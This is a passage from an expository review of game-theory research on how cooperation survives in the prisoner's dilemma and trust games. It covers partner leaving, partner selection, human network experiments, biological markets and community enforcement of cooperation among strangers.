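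Axelrod had two objections to the method. First, the lowest-scoring 10 percent of players periodically gave up their strategies and picked new ones at random. A cautious strategy that always scores slightly below average can flourish under this system because it never falls into the bottom tenth, but it would die out if each strategy's share of the population grew or shrank in proportion to its score. Second, the researchers had chosen the strategies themselves. How well a strategy does depends on which others it meets, so a different list might have produced a different winner. Axelrod recommended letting strategies evolve, with random mutations introducing new ones.

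Other researchers arrived at similar rules. In 2004, Athena Aktipis studied players who walk away from defectors. In 2010, Luis Izquierdo, Segismundo Izquierdo and Fernando Vega-Redondo used the term "conditional dissociation" for leaving in response to a partner's behaviour, and in 2014 they argued that it is enough to explain how cooperation emerges.

Joyce, Kennison and colleagues (2006), in *My Way or the Highway*, tested the rule with the standard payoffs and named it MOTH, after the title's initials. They compared it with seven others, including Tit for Tat, Always Defect, unconditional cooperation and a "hit and run" strategy that always defects and leaves. Each strategy began with ten players. The program paired everyone at random for a match of a fixed number of rounds, and anyone whose partnership ended during the match got a new unattached partner. After each match, each strategy's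 share of the players became proportional to the points it had earned. This avoids Axelrod's first objection.

The length of the matches mattered most. In short matches, strategies that defected in the first round did well. Somewhere between four and ten rounds, strategies that cooperated in the first round began to do better, and above ten rounds MOTH was very successful. In the worked example above, the cooperators likewise needed six rounds to make up for their early losses.

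Joyce and colleagues also tested MOTH and Tit for Tat separately against players who always cooperated and players who always defected. MOTH gained a majority when matches lasted four rounds, and Tit for Tat did so when they lasted five. In long matches, MOTH ended with about 90 percent of the players and Tit for Tat with about 85 percent. When small numbers of both entered a population of 300 players using the six other strategies, neither spread in five-round matches. In matches of 10 or 20 rounds, MOTH outnumbered Tit for Tat by roughly ten to one.

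One advantage of Tit for Tat over MOTH was that, together with unconditional cooperators, it eliminated the constant defectors in matches of more than 20 rounds. MOTH never did, even in the longest matches. This is probably because of how the program assigned new partners. When only one defector is left, a MOTH player who leaves it is paired with it again because nobody else is unattached. The defector then earns 5 points in every round, whereas a Tit for Tat player would have held it to 1 point per round after the first.

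Joyce and colleagues believe that Tit for Tat owed much of its fame to a tournament rule that players could not leave their partners. They add that leaving demands less of an animal's brain. To play Tit for Tat in the wild, an animal has to recognise another individual, perhaps months later, and remember what it did, while to follow MOTH it only has to move away from an unpleasant partner. They also cite an experiment by Boone and Macy, published in 1999, in which people used the opportunity to leave and cooperated more when they had it.

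But Joyce and colleagues also chose their strategies by hand, and they did not include mutation, so a strategy that died out could not return. None of their eight strategies had a trust-building phase that ended in cooperation. Their results show that MOTH can beat these rivals, but not that it would last against other strategies that might evolve.

### Letting the strategies evolve

Graser and colleagues ran the kind of simulation that Axelrod had asked for. They represented each strategy as a small automaton, a machine with a number of internal states. Each state tells the player to cooperate, defect or leave, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. A strategy with one trust-building round, for example, needs three states:

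1. Defect. If the partner also defects, go to the second state. Otherwise go to the third.
2. Cooperate. Remain in this state as long as the partner cooperates, and otherwise go to the third.
3. Leave.

Mutations could add or remove states, change what a state did, or change which state came next. Given enough mutations, any such machine could appear, so the researchers did not decide in advance which strategies would compete. The population had 100 players, and strategies with higher payoffs spread. When a player cooperated, that player lost 1 point and the partner gained b points. Pairs also broke up by chance, and new partners knew nothing about each other.

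They then ran the same simulation with machines that could only cooperate or defect, changing nothing else so that the comparison would isolate the option to leave. They tried values of b from 1 to 6, and chances of a pair surviving each round from 1 to 95 percent. Averaged over all these combinations, cooperation was 42 percent higher when players could leave, and it was not lower for any combination. The exact figure depends on the range, and would be larger if b stopped at 5 and smaller if it went up to 7. The overall result also held under several mutation procedures.

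Cooperation still repeatedly appeared and disappeared in both versions, because the option to leave does not prevent indirect invasion, in which harmless variants spread by chance and then allow harmful ones to spread. But populations escaped universal defection faster when players could leave.

The standard payoffs show one way this can happen. If everyone defects, a player who defects and then leaves earns 1 point a round like everyone else, so this strategy can become common by chance. Suppose it replaces the defectors who stay. A player with a new strategy might then defect in the first round, stay, and cooperate if the partner has also stayed. The new player earns 1 point with a partner who leaves, the same as the other players. If two players use the new strategy together, each earns 1 point in the first round and 3 in each later round, because both treat staying as a sign of willingness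 to cooperate.

Without the option to leave, a cooperator entering a population of defectors has to risk the sucker's payoff to find out whether a partner will cooperate. The option to leave removes the need to take that risk, so the cooperator has an advantage however likely the partnership is to break up. This does not guarantee that cooperation will last, but it makes universal defection less stable even when the shadow of the future is very short.

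### Is leaving a better punishment than defecting?

Graser and colleagues compared two strategies that begin with one round of defection and then cooperate. If the partner defects after that, a player using the first strategy leaves, while a player using the second defects until chance separates the pair. In their example, a pair has an 80 percent chance of surviving each round. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points, and mutual defection earns nothing. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 3 points (b in their formulas), and the cooperator loses 1. The table shows average points per round, calculated from their formulas, when some of the population always defects and never leaves.

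| Share of constant defectors | Cooperators who punish by defecting | Defectors they face | Cooperators who punish by leaving | Defectors they face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.60 | 0.48 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Half | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

When defectors are rare, defecting in return deters them better than leaving does. It keeps the defector with a partner who will not cooperate again, whereas leaving frees the defector to exploit someone else. For some payoffs and survival chances, cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if players punish by defecting but not if they punish by leaving.

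When half the population defects, cooperators who leave defectors outscore them by 0.71 points, while cooperators who stay and retaliate outscore them by 0.48. Leaving gives the larger lead because of assortment. Cooperators who leave defectors spend 74 percent of their rounds with other cooperators, while defectors spend 26 percent of theirs with cooperators. If nobody leaves, both figures are 50 percent.

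A player who has just discovered that a partner always defects can stay and defect, which earns 0 points from then on, or leave. Leaving may lead to another defector, in which case the player loses 1 point before leaving again. But it may lead to a cooperator, and a cooperative partnership earns the player 2 points a round for an average of five rounds, or 10 points in all. Leaving is therefore worthwhile if more than one in eleven unattached players is a cooperator.

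When cooperators are scarce, staying to retaliate against a defecting partner scores more than leaving, but constant defectors then outscore both kinds of cooperator. Graser and colleagues proved that this is true for every value of b, every survival chance and every length of the trust-building phase. So whenever cooperation is on its way to winning, players who leave score more than players who retaliate.

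Assortment can also slow indirect invasion. Suppose some players have lost the ability to punish. When constant defectors appear, these players stay with them and keep losing points, while players who leave can find one another. Leaving therefore removes more of the non-punishers than retaliation does, which makes it harder for defectors to take over. This advantage disappears if mutations are so rare that the non-punishers have either died out or replaced everyone else before a defector arrives. Cooperation sustained by leaving is then as vulnerable as cooperation sustained by retaliation.

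These benefits depend on leavers being able to find and keep a better partner. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) studies a different kind of leaving, in which players meet only once and either can withdraw. If one does, both receive a fixed payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Before playing, they can also agree to a commitment that nobody enforces. The option to withdraw made players more willing to commit, but they then mostly withdrew instead of cooperating. Withdrawing protected players from exploitation, but it did not bring cooperators together because there was no lasting partnership to gain.

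### Learning under four rules for staying

In the evolutionary models, players with successful strategies become more common. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied simulated agents who learn from their own rewards instead. Each agent has a single probability of cooperating, which it adjusts after playing a few rounds. The agents do not decide whether to leave. One of four rules decides for them:

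- Pairs always stay together.
- Pairs always separate.
- Pairs stay together only if both cooperated.
- Pairs stay together only if both defected.

Under each of the first two rules, the average course of learning led to universal defection. Permanent partnerships did no better than constant change because these agents could not make their next move depend on their partner's last one. Since nobody could retaliate, a long future with the same partner gave them no reason to cooperate. The result therefore does not count against Axelrod's argument, which requires reciprocity.

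The third rule, called "Out for Tat", raised cooperation if the agents differed enough to begin with. More surprisingly, so did the fourth. Suppose half the agents always cooperate and half always defect, and consider an agent who is about to play two rounds. Under the third rule, cooperating in the first round gives a 75 percent chance of a cooperative partner in the second, because the agent keeps a cooperator and gets a new draw after meeting a defector. Defecting always leads to a new draw, and so a 50 percent chance. Under the fourth rule, cooperating always leads to a new draw, and so a 50 percent chance, while defecting gives only a 25 percent chance, because the agent stays with any defector it meets. Under both rules, cooperating raises the chance of a cooperative partner by 25 percentage points.

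In general, this improvement equals the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating. If all agents are equally likely to cooperate, one partner is as good as another and the rules have no effect. Over two rounds, cooperation increases if the benefit from a partner's cooperation, multiplied by the variance, is more than twice the cost of cooperating. Since the variance of a probability cannot exceed one quarter, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost. (Russell and colleagues give four times, but their formula implies eight.) With more rounds, the benefit can be smaller relative to the cost, because good partners have longer to gain from each other's cooperation.

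Even when the condition held, not all of the population became cooperative. In simulations with 1,000 agents, the third and fourth rules produced one group that mostly cooperated and another that mostly defected. Identical agents could also split this way if they learned quickly, because chance differences in their early rewards then led them to behave differently. The researchers imposed the rules, but they cite other work in which learning agents that could choose when to leave adopted Out for Tat to avoid exploitation.

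## Partner selection as an objection to persistence

In most models where players can leave a partner, they draw each new one at random. People usually approach those they expect to do well with, turn others down, and deal with some partners more often than others. Boero, Bravo and Squazzoni (2010), in *Trust and Partner Selection in Social Networks*, argued that this selectiveness, rather than the stability of links, makes cooperation robust. They were arguing against Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod, whose simulated populations cooperated when partners stayed the same and defected when partners changed.

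### The argument

The objection has four steps:

1. Most studies of cooperation assume that people cannot choose whom they deal with, although in real life they often can.
2. If two people respond to each other's behaviour and trust breaks down between them, a permanent link leaves them defecting on each other indefinitely.
3. If they can leave, cooperators escape from such links and find other cooperators, while free-riders lose partners.
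4. Lasting cooperation therefore depends more on people's ability to select partners than on the stability of their links.

When links are permanent, a single mistake traps two Grim Trigger players in mutual defection. Links were also permanent in the populations of Cohen and colleagues, but these recovered from early defection because players copied the few cooperators that errors produced. Lock-in is therefore a serious danger for pairs who never change their strategies, but a smaller one where players learn from others.

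Cohen and colleagues claimed that lasting links can be enough for cooperation. Showing that partner selection also produces cooperation would not refute this claim. Boero and colleagues had to show that lasting links fail where selection succeeds, and they designed their simulations to test this.

### An investment game with 108 students

In spring 2009, 108 students at the universities of Brescia and Turin played an investment game on computers. An investor and a trustee each start with 10 units. The investor sends the trustee any part of the 10, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee chooses how much to return. If the investor sends 4 units, the trustee has 22. If the trustee then returns 5, the investor ends with 11 and the trustee with 17, so both gain. But a trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who expects this sends nothing.

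The students played ten rounds in groups of 18 and took turns in the two roles. They knew the number of rounds, and the computer gave them a new random partner each round. Investors put in 3.48 units on average and got 2.79 back, so they lost money by trusting strangers.

Boero and colleagues then built simulated agents that behaved like individual students. They could estimate the behaviour of 105 of the 108, using three numbers for each:

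investment = α + β × (last return − last investment)

return = γ × (10 + 3 × investment received)

Here α is the student's basic willingness to invest, β measures the reaction to the last gain or loss, and γ is the share of their holdings the student returned as trustee. Students who invested more also tended to return more.

The researchers placed these agents on several fixed networks and on networks that changed. On the changing networks, an agent became dissatisfied when its return fell from the previous period, and a link broke if either partner was dissatisfied. The simulations used two rules for forming new links after a break. Under the last-link rule, an agent got a new partner only if it had none left. Under the replacement rule, one of the two former partners, chosen at random, always formed a new link, so the total number of links stayed the same.

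The table shows average units per exchange, over 30 periods for fixed networks and over the last ten of 30 for changing networks.

| Who plays whom | Investment | Return |
|---|---|---|
| The students themselves | 3.48 | 2.79 |
| Agents with new random partners | 3.56 | 2.76 |
| Fixed pairs | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 3.57 | 2.76 |
| Fixed network of mostly local links | 3.57 | 2.76 |
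| Fixed network with a few very well-connected agents | 3.61 | 2.80 |
| Last-link rule, starting from pairs | 3.68 | 2.96 |
| Last-link rule, starting with everyone linked | 3.68 | 2.97 |
| Replacement rule, starting from pairs | 4.63 | 5.58 |
| Replacement rule, starting from ten links each | 4.49 | 5.02 |

Fixed networks made almost no difference, whatever their shape. Under the replacement rule, returns nearly doubled and investing became profitable.

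No agent became more trustworthy, however, because γ never changed. Suppose one trustee returns 10 percent of its holdings and another returns 30 percent. The average return is 20 percent if they take part in equally many exchanges, but 25 percent if the second takes part in three times as many as the first. Similarly, in the simulations, trustworthy agents kept their links and gained new ones, so a larger share of all exchanges involved them. With new random partners, the average return was about 13 percent of what the average trustee held, compared with about 23 percent under the replacement rule.

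This was still a real gain. Each invested unit creates two more, so the average exchange created 9.3 units instead of 7.1, and the number of exchanges stayed the same. But in a typical run that started from pairs, many agents ended up with no partner and did not share in the gain.

The last-link rule gave dissatisfied agents the same freedom to leave but achieved very little. Any agent that lost its last link was guaranteed a new partner, even if it was among the least trustworthy, while trustworthy agents could not replace most of the links they lost. Even in populations that started with 103 links per agent, the average soon fell to 1.67. Boero and colleagues concluded that partner selection by itself increases trust, but their results suggest that it does so only if trustworthy agents can gain links and untrustworthy ones can be left with none.

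### Could persistence have worked in these simulations?

In the simulations of Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod, lasting links helped because successful cooperators stayed next to the players who had copied them. The agents of Boero and colleagues never copied one another, so this process could not begin. If the students had not reacted to their last return (β = 0), each agent would have invested the same amount in every exchange, and the average investment would have been identical on every network that gave everyone equally many exchanges. The small differences between the fixed networks show that the students' reactions did little to make average investment depend on the network.

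The older shadow of the future could not operate either. Each simulated trustee returned the same share to everyone, so it could not reward a generous investor or punish a mean one. Boero and colleagues had also estimated the students' behaviour from games with changing strangers because they wanted to exclude direct reciprocity. Duffy and Ochs found that people cooperate far more with lasting partners than with changing ones. An agent based on how a student treats strangers may therefore be a poor guide to how that student would treat the same partner for 30 periods.

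The simulations do not show the lock-in of the second step, since agents on fixed networks never fell into mutual defection. They kept investing about 3.6 units each period.

Copying might have strengthened the case for selection. Under the replacement rule, agents who returned more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.95 in the last ten periods, so others would have had reason to imitate them. On the fixed networks, agents who returned more earned less. But their advantage under replacement came from having more exchanges, each of which brought a new endowment of 10 units. Players in Cohen and colleagues' simulations compared average scores per round, which makes generosity less attractive because a trustee who returns more keeps less of each investment.

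There may also be a misunderstanding about the word "linkage". In their 2002 paper, Axelrod and colleagues found that persistence made clustering unnecessary. They defined clustering as "the correlation of linkage patterns", meaning the overlap between people's contacts. Boero and colleagues describe the paper as holding that persistence made more complex linkage patterns unnecessary, which would include partner selection if it covered every way of forming links. Axelrod and colleagues did not compare stable links with chosen ones in that paper, but they had not overlooked selection, since they mention other experiments of theirs in which agents picked partners by arbitrary labels.

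The experiments on fixed human networks support the objection better than these simulations do. Cooperation declined in most of those experiments, even though people could react to the same neighbours round after round.

### Choosing and refusing partners

Boero and colleagues could not observe how students would choose partners, so they had to invent the relinking rules. Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues had earlier modelled the choice itself in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). They simulated 30 players, each of whom estimated how many points a game with each of the others was worth. Every estimate began at 3 points, the reward for mutual cooperation. In each of 150 rounds, a player offered a game to the player it rated highest and refused offers from anyone it rated below 1.6. After a game, the new estimate was 70 percent of the old one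 plus 30 percent of the points just earned.

The table follows one player's estimate of a partner when the same thing happens in every game.

| What happens in each game | After 1 game | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (3 points) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The partner exploits the player (0 points) | 2.10 | 1.47, refuses | | |
| Both defect (1 point) | 2.40 | 1.98 | 1.69 | 1.48, refuses |

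A constant defector can therefore exploit each of 29 cooperators twice, or 58 times in all, before everyone refuses to play. Smucker, Stanley and Ashlock (1994), in *Analyzing Social Network Structures in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that even unconditional cooperators can survive an invasion of constant defectors in this model. Without choice and refusal, these cooperators would have no defence, because they never retaliate.

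When Ashlock and colleagues let strategies evolve among players who could choose and refuse partners, most populations either came to cooperate fully or settled into a pattern where each player defected about once against each of the others and then cooperated. When partners were assigned at random and could not be refused, many populations never reached full cooperation, and average scores varied much more from run to run.

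Active choice can also help exploiters. Some players defected in their first game with each partner and cooperated afterwards. Against an unconditional cooperator, the exploiter earned 5 points in that first game and raised its estimate of the partner to 3.6, so it kept coming back. The cooperator's estimate of the exploiter fell to 2.1, which was still tolerable. Both gained from the many cooperative games that followed. At first the cooperators scored highest and became more common, but once there were enough of them to exploit, the exploiters outscored them and usually wiped them out.

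In some populations, everyone defected on everyone else until no player would accept another's offer, and from then on each collected a fixed payoff for staying alone. Ashlock and colleagues called these players wallflowers. With the usual settings, this payoff was 1.6 points a round, which is better than mutual defection but little more than half the reward for mutual cooperation.

Isolation became common when the payoff for staying alone or being refused was high, and also when players were quick to refuse. If a player's old estimate of a partner made up only 40 percent of the new one, being exploited once lowered it from 3 to 1.2, and the cooperator would never play that partner again. Two mutual defections had the same effect. A lone cooperator in such a population lost points to each defector it met and left no offspring. When Ashlock and colleagues doubled the population to 60 and gave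 players more rounds, isolation disappeared, probably because more populations started with at least two cooperators who could find each other.

They also let players' tolerance evolve. The minimum acceptable estimate rose to about 2.1 on average, which is just the level at which being exploited once leads a player to refuse a partner. The average score was about 2.8 points, lower than in populations with the more tolerant fixed setting. Intolerance can spread even though it leaves players in some populations with nobody to play with.

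Boero and colleagues cite another simulation, which Esther Hauk published in 2001. Its players learned to tell trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones and rewarded or punished them by choosing whom to play with, so cheaters could not thrive.

### Friends and strangers

These models require each player to remember everyone else, which is plausible in a group of 30 but hardly in one of 2,000. In *Friendship, cliquishness, and the emergence of cooperation*, Hruschka and Henrich (2006) limited memory to a few preferred partners, usually three. In each round, players first tried to pair up with a preferred partner who also preferred them. The computer matched the rest at random. Players sometimes defected by mistake or failed to meet a preferred partner.

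The strategy that usually succeeded, which Hruschka and Henrich call a "cliquer", cooperates with its preferred partners and forgives them occasional defections. It also cooperates with strangers until it has three of these partners, and then usually defects on everybody else.

A cliquer judges partners by a running score in which the latest game counts as much as all earlier games combined. Under this rule, it tolerates more defections from old partners than from new ones. In one version of the game, the score approaches 0.67 after long cooperation. If the partner then starts to defect, the score falls to 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08, and the cliquer drops the partner at the third defection because the score is then below 0.15. A partner who has cooperated only once starts from 0.33 and is dropped after two defections.

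When one move in twenty went wrong, as few as eight cliquers in a population of 400 could take over from constant defectors. Out for Tat, which leaves after any defection and always cooperates with strangers, died out under the same conditions. At that error rate, two Out for Tat players can expect a mistake after about ten rounds, and then both return to a pool full of defectors. Without errors, Out for Tat took over every time from a starting share of 1 percent.

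Unlike the nice strategies that did well in Axelrod's tournaments, cliquers often defect first when they meet strangers. Hruschka and Henrich found that, wherever cooperation had an advantage, players with enough partners evolved to defect on strangers more than 60 percent of the time, and usually 80 to 90 percent. Partner selection can therefore produce reliable cooperation within small groups but very little between them.

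### Biological markets

In 1994, Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein interpreted partner choice among animals in economic terms. In what they called biological markets, supply and demand determine how partner choice affects cooperation. Redouan Bshary and Noë later applied the idea to cleaner fish and the reef fish they clean.

The threat to leave protects whichever side is scarce. If ten clients are waiting for every cleaner, a cleaner that cheats a client loses nothing when that client leaves, because another is already there. If there are ten cleaners for every client, a cheated client can easily go elsewhere, and the cleaner may wait a long time for another client. The more numerous side may have to accept poor treatment even though it is just as free to leave.

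Smucker and colleagues give two examples of selective cooperation. Male guppies choose companions for the dangerous job of inspecting a predator up close, and are less willing to go with one that hung back before. Salmon fishermen in southeast Alaska share information about where fish are within small, carefully chosen groups, and expel anyone who takes information without giving any. In both cases, cheats lose partners they would benefit from having again.

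### Experiments in which people change partners

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared four arrangements. Cooperation declined when people kept the same neighbours throughout, when the experimenters reshuffled everyone after each round, and when people could change their links only occasionally. Cooperation stayed high when people could change their links often. These participants tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

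This supports the objection more directly than the simulations of Boero and colleagues do, because real people sustained cooperation on a network they could change but not on a fixed one. Cooperation also failed when the network changed at random, so change alone was not enough to sustain it.

In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) considered the effect in that experiment small and suspected its design was the reason. Its participants could make or break links only with people the computer had picked at random, and they could not refuse a new link. In their own experiment, Wang and colleagues let people choose whom to approach and whom to drop. Either partner could end a link, but both had to agree to a new one.

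Participants played 12 rounds in groups of 24, and each started with five partners. In each round, players made one choice that applied to all their partners, and they could see what everyone had done in up to five previous rounds. The experimenters varied how often players could change links and how many changes they could make each time. Players earned no points from people they weren't linked to. The next table gives the points per partner in the original game and in a later version.

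| Outcome | Original game | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Defecting on a cooperator | 7 | 7 |
| Both defect | 1 | −1 |
| Cooperating with a defector | −1 | −5 |

In the original game, cooperation declined on fixed networks. When people could change links after every round or every third round, it stayed between 80 and 100 percent for most of the game, then fell steeply as the end approached. One change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough to increase cooperation significantly. More frequent changes brought further but smaller gains, with no sign of the minimum speed that some theories had predicted.

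People rarely punished defectors by leaving them. Only 10 percent of the changes to links were deletions, and cooperators accepted about 40 percent of the links that defectors proposed. This was because someone with one change to make could gain 4 points a round by adding a cooperator but save only 1 by dropping a defector. Where people could make several changes a round, almost everybody was soon linked to everybody else. They could then have dropped defectors without giving up the chance to add a cooperator, but when a few people defected in later rounds, the cooperators started defecting too.

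In the later version, a cooperator gained 4 points by adding another cooperator and saved 5 by dropping a defector. Two defectors were also better off without each other. Deletions rose to 22 percent of changes. In seven of the nine games where people could change links, more than 90 percent cooperated in nine of the 12 rounds. The larger loss from being exploited gave people a reason to use their freedom to leave, although it might have been expected to discourage cooperation.

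One weakness is that only 108 people filled the 2,256 places in the 94 games, so the average participant played about 21 times. Wang and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis, but the results describe a small and experienced group.

Participants could also see how strangers had behaved, so a defector risked losing future partners as well as present ones. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson tested experimentally whether cooperation depends on such information (abstract reprinted in Bownds 2018). They found very high cooperation on changing networks even when people knew nothing about others' reputations. They also identified realistic conditions in which fixed networks produced just as much cooperation, which counts against any general claim that cooperation can be sustained by partner selection but not by persistence.

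### How fast should links change?

In the simulations of Cohen and colleagues, replacing half of the partners at random in each period destroyed cooperation. By contrast, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, found that cooperators took over more easily when players adjusted their links faster relative to their strategies. Their model had 1,000 players with about 30 links each. When players adjusted their links fast enough, everyone cooperated, even in the version of the prisoner's dilemma least favorable to cooperation.

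The two results are compatible because different links change in each case. Random replacement breaks up pairs of cooperators as often as any other pairs, whereas players who adjust their links based on their partners' behavior break the bad ones and keep the good ones. Fast adjustment can therefore make cooperative partnerships more secure and exploitative ones shorter.

Experiments with people suggest that partners can also change too quickly. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (2013) reports that cooperation among 1,529 people in 90 networks was highest when links changed at an intermediate rate. When links changed too slowly, people kept many partners, including defectors. Wang and colleagues found no decline in cooperation at high rates, even when people could change all 23 possible links every round, possibly because their participants chose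 whom to approach and could refuse those who approached them.

Outside intervention can also improve partner selection. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied 1,024 participants in 64 networks, some of which included simple computer programs. When the programs intervened in people's choice of partners, using only local information, cooperation rose from 60.4 percent at the start to 79.4 percent at the end.

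### Does selection replace continuity or create it?

People who choose their partners arguably no longer need a long future with any one of them to sustain cooperation. In the model of Ashlock and colleagues, when everyone cooperates, all the estimates stay at 3 and players pick partners at random. Each pair then meets about ten times in 150 rounds, and Smucker and colleagues report that full cooperation can last with an average of only 10.2 games per pair. If the estimates start slightly below 3, players stay with the first partner who cooperates, and if they start slightly above, players rotate through the whole group. Full cooperation appeared in all three cases. The prospect of losing all partners deterred defection, and that prospect does not depend on having a regular partner.

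The possibility of gaining new partners can have a similar effect. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) found in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* that people on changing networks were not much influenced by cooperative neighbours. The researchers suggest that these people cooperate to attract new partners, and that the reward from future interactions with them can make cooperation worthwhile even if most present neighbours defect.

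But these examples still rely on some kind of continuity. The 30 players in the model of Ashlock and colleagues belong to a closed group, so a defector soon runs out of victims. In a group of 1,000, the same defector could exploit each of the other 999 players twice if they were cooperators who learned only from their own experience, so it would be far from running out of victims after 150 rounds.

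There is also good evidence that people and simulated players who are free to leave often stay. Hruschka and Henrich recorded 49,038 partnerships that lasted at least two games in one simulation. About 11 percent ended after the second game, and 9 percent of the remainder after the third. Once a pair had played ten games, the chance of another was about 96 percent, a rate the researchers had not set in advance. If deaths had been random, they alone would have ended 2 percent of partnerships per round, so established partners seldom separated by choice.

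The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows the same thing. Nine in ten changes to the network added a link, so most of the partnerships people formed lasted. Cooperation flourished while participants mostly added partners rather than replacing them.

Uncertainty makes people more likely to stay with a partner. Boero and colleagues cite an experiment by Peter Kollock in which traders who were unsure of each other's honesty came to prefer long-term partners. Joel Podolny observed that investment bankers in more uncertain markets were more likely to deal with colleagues they already knew from past deals. In experiments in the United States and Japan, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues also found that uncertainty encouraged commitment. But people who trusted others more formed committed relationships less often, apparently because they valued the freedom to try someone new more than the safety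 of a known partner.

These findings suggest revising Axelrod's model more than replacing it. In that model, the chance of meeting again, w, is the same whatever the players do. When people select their partners, w depends on their behaviour. It can be 0.96 for two established cooperators and close to zero for someone who has just cheated. Losing a partner is then a punishment because a good partnership would otherwise have continued. If good partnerships also ended quickly by chance, a defector would have little to lose, as the earlier break-up calculations showed.

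None of these experiments measured how much of the benefit of selection comes from keeping good partners and how much from avoiding bad ones. An experimenter could test this by letting people choose and leave partners freely while breaking up some cooperative pairs at random. If cooperation survived frequent random break-ups, avoiding defectors would be enough to sustain it. A collapse would mean that selection works mainly by giving cooperators a future together.

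## Cooperation between people who may never meet again

People who choose their partners usually keep the good ones, so they are likely to deal with the same people again. But someone may also send money to an online seller in another country and never deal with that seller again. Theorists have proposed that such dealings stay honest without the prospect of another meeting because other people punish cheats, because strangers learn how a person has behaved, or because people help those who resemble them.

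### How one defection spreads

Kandori proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened in their own games. Players get a random partner in every round and cannot recognise anyone. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. This is Grim Trigger applied to a whole community. The victims punish innocent people, who do the same to others, until defection comes back to the player who started it.

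Suppose there are four players with the standard payoffs, and one of them defects. In the next round, the defector has a one in three chance of meeting the same victim, and then they both defect. Otherwise the defector and the victim each meet one of the two remaining cooperators, and from the following round on all four players defect. Let V be what the defector can expect from the second round onwards, beyond the 1 point a round from mutual defection. Exploiting a cooperator brings 4 extra points, so

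V = (2/3) × 4 + (1/3)wV, which gives V = 8/(3 − w).

Defecting is therefore worth 4 + wV extra points, and steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − w). Steady cooperation is worth at least as much as defecting if w is 0.69 or higher, compared with a threshold of 0.5 with a fixed partner.

In a large group, the number of defectors roughly doubles each round until most people defect. The next table gives approximate thresholds for larger groups.

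| Players | Rounds in which the first defector meets a cooperator | Lowest w that deters the first defection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | about 20 | 0.965 |

The threshold rises slowly, but at any given w some groups are too large. When w is 0.9, the limit is roughly 140 players.

### Will the victims retaliate?

Victims must also be willing to carry out the threat. A victim who knows of only one defection may prefer not to retaliate, because retaliating speeds up the collapse of cooperation.

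Suppose the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, in a very large group of very patient players. A victim who defects on the next partner gains 1 point at once. If the victim cooperates for one more round, the following round will have three defectors rather than four, which delays the collapse of cooperation by about 0.4 of a round. During that time, the victim can take 4 points from cooperators instead of getting 1 point from defectors, so the delay is worth about 1.2 points. The victim therefore does better by cooperating for the extra round, and a player who foresees this has no reason to fear retaliation. With a temptation payoff of 5, retaliating gains 2 points and the delay is worth only about 1.7, so the threat of retaliation is credible.

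Kandori's theorem assumes a sucker's payoff low enough that victims retaliate for fear of being exploited again. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, points out that this loss has to become implausibly large as the group grows. In a group of 1,000, the victim's next partner has only a 1 in 999 chance of being the original defector. In the example with a temptation payoff of 4, the sucker's payoff would have to be about −240.

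A single mistake also destroys cooperation for good. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, avoided both problems with a random signal that all players see after each round. With some probability the signal triggers an amnesty, after which everyone cooperates again. Amnesties make the punishment milder, and their probability can be set so that a player in a fully cooperative group is just indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Once others have begun to defect, one more defector speeds the collapse less, so a victim prefers to retaliate. In the four-player example with w at 0.95, this requires an amnesty after about 28 percent of rounds.

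Ellison also showed that very patient players don't need the signal. They can treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and let a defection in one game affect only that game. If w is 0.99, the next round of the same game has a weight of only about 0.90, which weakens the punishment much as an amnesty does. Camera (2024) describes another compromise, a norm that combines direct sanctions with a community sanction that comes and goes. This norm deters defection less than permanent punishment does but gives people more reason to punish.

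With amnesties, cooperation can survive occasional independent mistakes. People who always defect are harder to deal with because they keep defecting after every amnesty. A player who thinks there are many of them may see no point in cooperating again. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) argue that any large population is likely to include some people who don't respond to incentives as the theory assumes, and they show that even a small fraction of them undermines contagious punishment. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) similarly concludes from a survey of this literature that communities need to direct punishment at particular people, which takes a lot of information and communication.

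### Strangers in the laboratory

*Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (Duffy and Ochs, 2008) compares fixed and changing partners to test Kandori's idea. In the main sessions, 14 students at the University of Pittsburgh played games with a 90 percent chance of another round. They earned 20 cents each for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection, 30 for defecting on a cooperator and nothing for cooperating with a defector. Duffy and Ochs checked that contagious punishment could sustain full cooperation with these payoffs in groups of up to 30.

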